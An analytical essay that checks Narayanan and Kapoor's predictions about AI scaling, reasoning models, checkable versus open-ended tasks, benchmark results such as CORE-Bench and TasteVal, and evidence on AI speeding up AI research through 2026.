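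Companies could also have models write new training data. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such synthetic data was useful for filling specific gaps, such as in mathematics or rare languages, but would not replace human text. They allowed for exceptions like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games. It played against itself, using a slow search to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone. Training then taught the network to pick those moves directly, so the next search started from a stronger network. They thought something similar might work for code but not for translation, and expected such cases to be rare.

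The exception has become a large part of the industry's work. In reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful approach more likely. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan names synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the main uses of Anthropic's computing power. It is harder to tell whether synthetic text has replaced human text in pretraining, because the leading companies keep what is in their training data secret.

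### Smaller models and bigger training runs

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that training a small model for longer can be cheaper overall than training a larger one, because a developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for a single task. Prices in 2024 suggested that companies were training smaller models for longer. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable.

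They added that Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model had used 20 times as much training computation as the original Llama of roughly the same size. A common rule of thumb lets anyone check this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The original model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.2 × 10²² operations. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10²³, about 17 times as many, so "20 times" is a fair rounding. The rule also gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁵.

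This described 2024 well, but developers later returned to large models and now sell a range of sizes. The observation that "the biggest model isn't the most capable" no longer holds for Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 has a bigger base than Opus 5.5 and scores slightly higher on the company's capability index, 179.4 against 177.4.

Epoch AI had meanwhile made the most careful case that scaling could continue. Training computation had been growing about fourfold a year. The researchers asked whether anything physical would stop this before 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow:

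| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

They concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations were likely feasible, 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model had needed 27 megawatts, and a run on the 2030 trend would use 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips (4×), lower numerical precision (2×) and longer training (3×) would together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. That is huge for one project but small compared with the roughly 1,200 gigawatts of installed capacity in the United States.

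This is more compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it seems. They had called scaling a business decision and compared it to processor clock speeds, which chipmakers stopped raising in the 2000s when it was no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It later argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that ever larger data centres would take longer to build.

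Neither side's picture fits Anthropic's models very well. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold annual growth for three years from GPT-4 would have given 1.3 × 10²⁷, so these models used less than a tenth of what the trend implied. Yet Anthropic had earlier said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger.

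backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models did exceed the figure, which would be consistent with the word "most".

Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, efficiency would rise 216-fold. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then match a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations using 2023 methods, which is around 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

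Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. The total supply is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Some algorithms also deliver most of their benefit only at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives 91 times. Without larger training runs, most of that gain would have gone unnoticed, so it may be impossible to cleanly separate the contributions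 of scale and algorithms.

### "Virtually no chance"

The essay's most quoted claim is that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". This is very hard to test because no leading developer has relied on scaling alone. If AGI arrived tomorrow, it would also have been built with reinforcement learning, tools and better algorithms, so the claim would still be true. Aschenbrenner wasn't predicting that scaling alone would be enough either, since he counted algorithms and "unhobbling" as well as computation.

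AGI has no agreed definition. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one, AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human, and complain that chief executives have watered the term down until it means nothing. They prefer a "ladder of generality", on which each step is a new kind of system that takes less effort to apply to a new task. They say nobody knows how many steps remain. Reasoning models could count as the next step, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor were right that another was coming.

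But the same passage says that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far the current approach would go, and "virtually no chance" is itself a very confident prediction of this kind.

### Should anyone defer to insiders?

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry opinion flipped within weeks, and people began to say that model scaling was dead. Narayanan and colleagues called this premature. They wrote that more scaling would need new ideas, but that nobody had shown that developers had tried many and failed. Perplexity fell in 2026, which proved them right.

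Capabilities kept improving in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared.

They also concluded from the episode that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to industry insiders. They argued that private knowledge puts insiders ahead by a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast, and that academia has as much technical expertise as industry. Whistleblowers who eventually came forward had mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else. Insiders also have commercial incentives. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money, then declared the age of scaling over once he ran a startup with much less capital.

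Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts is the best available test, and its results count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and almost everyone else was too cautious. A reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

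Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He had expected progress to fall between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and it stayed on the faster one. Over this period, simply extrapolating the recent trend would have given better predictions than most of the experts made, although Narayanan and Kapoor had titled a section of their June essay "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation".

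The test has limits, because eighteen months of unusually fast progress will make any habitual optimist look accurate. The same optimism about self-driving cars was wrong for most of a decade. Predictions also do worse when they are held to strict deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a tiny sample, but being a year late matters a lot to a company that has planned around the date.

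Deference is also harder to justify on social effects, where Narayanan and colleagues most wanted it to end. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

Their claim that insiders know little more than outsiders has held up less well. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, nearly seven points above anything it had released. That lead may amount to only months, but months matter more when progress is this fast. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

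## Whether reasoning models improve only at tasks that can be checked

When model scaling seemed to stall in late 2024, many people in the industry turned to inference scaling. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan and colleagues predicted that this would bring rapid but uneven progress, with large gains on problems that have clear answers and small gains elsewhere. Models have since improved a great deal at checkable tasks. It is harder to say how much they have improved at other tasks, partly because nobody has an easy way to score them.

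### Why mathematics and not translation

Narayanan and colleagues gave two reasons to expect gains in mathematics and code. Language models were bad at symbolic reasoning but could do better by writing out the steps. A correct solution is also often easier to recognise than to find, so a model can keep trying until its program passes the tests. Neither advantage helps much with translation. A model that has never seen an idiom in a rare language can't work out its meaning by thinking for longer.

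OpenAI's o1 fitted this account. It did much better than GPT-4o on exams in mathematics and physics and on the law school admission test, somewhat better in biology and econometrics, and hardly any better in English. It showed no improvement in writing. The essay called this evidence spotty, and most of it came from exams, whose weaknesses Narayanan and Kapoor had been pointing out for two years.

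They also thought progress would become less predictable. Model scaling had improved almost everything at once, whereas inference scaling was a collection of techniques that each worked on some problems. They recalled that reinforcement learning had produced breakthroughs in Atari games a decade earlier, and that many researchers had wrongly expected those methods to lead to AGI.

OpenAI announced o3 two days after the essay appeared. It reported that o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, up from o1's 83.3%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from o1's 48.9%. On FrontierMath, o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, where earlier models had solved about 2%. These results show rapid progress, but they give little evidence of whether it was uneven, because a program can check the answers on all three benchmarks.

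### The limits of trying again

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws", that how much repeated attempts can improve a model's results depends on the checker.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right. The checker accepts every right answer, but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 69% of the time. In general:

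share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

Here p is the model's success rate on one attempt and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, the model has a 96% chance of producing an answer the checker accepts, but that answer is right only 69% of the time. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on its first attempt will be more accurate, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

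The researchers tested this on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used its standard tests as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. One program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they were given.

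This explains why performance levels off, but not why it falls. For it to fall, the tasks must differ in difficulty and accepted wrong answers must carry a penalty. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks with the same checker as before. On each attempt, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the others. The model stops at the first answer the checker accepts, earning one point if that answer is right and losing one if it is wrong.

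| Attempts allowed per task | Points from easy tasks | Points from hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | −2.0 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 42.9 | −7.2 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 45.2 | −15.2 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 45.2 | −31.6 | 13.6 |

The model finishes nearly all the easy tasks within a few attempts. After that, mostly hard ones remain, where only about 17% of accepted answers are right, so further attempts lose points. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, and the best number of attempts was often below 10. When they set the penalty for a bug at four times the reward for a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The December essay says that performance "starts to decrease after about 10 attempts" without mentioning the penalty for wrong answers. Without that penalty, performance levels off but doesn't fall.

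The argument also has a large exception for proof checkers, which never accept a false proof, so f is zero. More attempts then keep helping as long as the model has any chance of success, which is one reason AI has done so well on open problems in mathematics. The paper also covers only repeated sampling from an unchanged model, not the training that produced o1. Kapoor and Narayanan suspected that imperfect checkers would limit that training too, but reasoning models have improved so fast at programming that the limit can't have been very tight.

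### How CORE-Bench went from 24% to 95%

One of the essay's predictions, about CORE-Bench, is unusually easy to check against later results. The Princeton group built this benchmark in 2024 to test whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In December 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 38%.

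Narayanan and colleagues thought reasoning might still be useful for agents. They suggested that scaffold designers had written their prompts for ordinary models, and that developers hadn't yet trained reasoning models with feedback from real tools, such as a program's error messages. They thought both problems looked fairly easy to fix, and that fixing them might let agents build whole apps from a prompt.

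A year later, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the group's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. He also found grading errors. The team had allowed for small variations in numerical answers, but the grader rejected harmless rounding differences when the team's own three test runs had agreed exactly. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. After the team checked the answers by hand and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online, the score rose to 95%. The group announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

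So the prediction was right, and the obstacles lasted about a year. But on the group's own *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, GPT-5's best score is 27%, barely above o1-mini's. Anyone who read these scores as measures of the models would have wrongly concluded that agents hardly improved that year.

Claude Code wasn't simply a better scaffold either, as the scores before the grading corrections show:

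| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team didn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its own tool, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. In either case, a score measures the model and scaffold together, and a company that publishes a score without naming the scaffold omits a factor that can nearly double the result.

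The grading errors mattered less when the best agents scored around 20%. They became obvious only once an agent could find correct solutions that the designers hadn't thought of. A benchmark can therefore be least accurate just as people start asking whether AI has solved it. Scoring 95% on CORE-Bench is still easier than real reproduction, because the team chose papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and asked only about selected results.

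### Two papers, six days

Reproducing a paper is still a checkable task. Narayanan and Kapoor's group set up the CRUX project to test agents on longer and messier work. In its first test, an agent running Opus 4.6 built and shipped an iPhone app without human help, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had thought possible in the 2024 essay.

The second test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. One question was whether a developer can measure and control a language model's "personality" by adjusting its internal weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data.

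Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Most of the collaborators whom the team had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, and were too pessimistic. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues describe five kinds of failure:

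- The agents misjudged what a good paper needed. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats. Their own AI reviewer never once recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but neither agent redesigned its study.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then spent the remaining days arguing that no such alarm could exist.
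- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They forgot instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not do this kind of research unaided. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, since the study had only five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots without reasoning. The fifth run used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own scaffold and had most of the same failures, although it managed its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

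The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. The team released the reviews and the logs it could make public so that others could judge.

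The original authors had worked for months, and nobody asked a researcher to answer either question in six days, so there was no human comparison. That would matter more if the agents had run out of time, but one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

The AI reviews complicate the division between checkable and uncheckable work. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use it to train better researchers, and open-ended research becomes more like a checkable task. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether their reviewers had that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

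### Faster research on narrower problems

Later in 2026, other groups published measurements that look very different. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave each model 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model only proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them, so programming skill mattered less. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

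Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about $282 a run, against $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, which failed the CRUX research test, had a multiplier of 0.84. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

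If the same kind of improvement carried over to open-ended research, the CRUX result would already be out of date, but there are some reasons to doubt that it does. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research judgment, notes that TasteVal gives the model its problem. TasteVal also provides a quick and accurate score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score available, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

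Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. They were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this.

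None of the 540 AI submissions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people in that position would combine known methods, which was enough to do well on these tasks.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it.

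Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it can't show that models are improving equally fast at open-ended ones. It does show that AI can speed up AI research considerably while people still make many of the decisions, which counts against reading the CRUX result as evidence that acceleration was far off. Kirgis and colleagues were careful not to draw that conclusion, and said they didn't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

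### Delegated tasks and automated research

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervised. Anthropic also reported that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

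IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Using a company's own models to rate their contribution is not ideal. Still, a consistent bias would affect both the February and August ratings, so the rise is more convincing than the exact percentage.

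In a Substack note that month, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a process. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes a July interview in which he had explained the distinction. He expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely enough, and people to keep the work that can't be specified that way, including deciding what to do next. Even a long list of tasks can miss this work, because much of it happens between the tasks.

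He draws the same distinction when he discusses AI self-improvement in *What will be left for us to work on?*. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its successor and keeps whatever raises a score, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He accepts that the first could soon make models much faster and more efficient, but doubts that it leads to the second, because creativity is hard to check.

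This concedes a lot, because it allows for AI taking over every well-specified part of AI research. It also treats creativity and checkability as opposites, which is hard to defend after the recent proofs. A computer can check a finished proof, but finding one for a famous open problem takes ideas that generations of mathematicians didn't have.

His point about processes is stronger because simple arithmetic supports it. If AI makes half of a research project a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the project by the same factor, it goes about nine times as fast. The work that people still do can hold back progress for a long time, but this limit weakens quickly as their share of the work shrinks.
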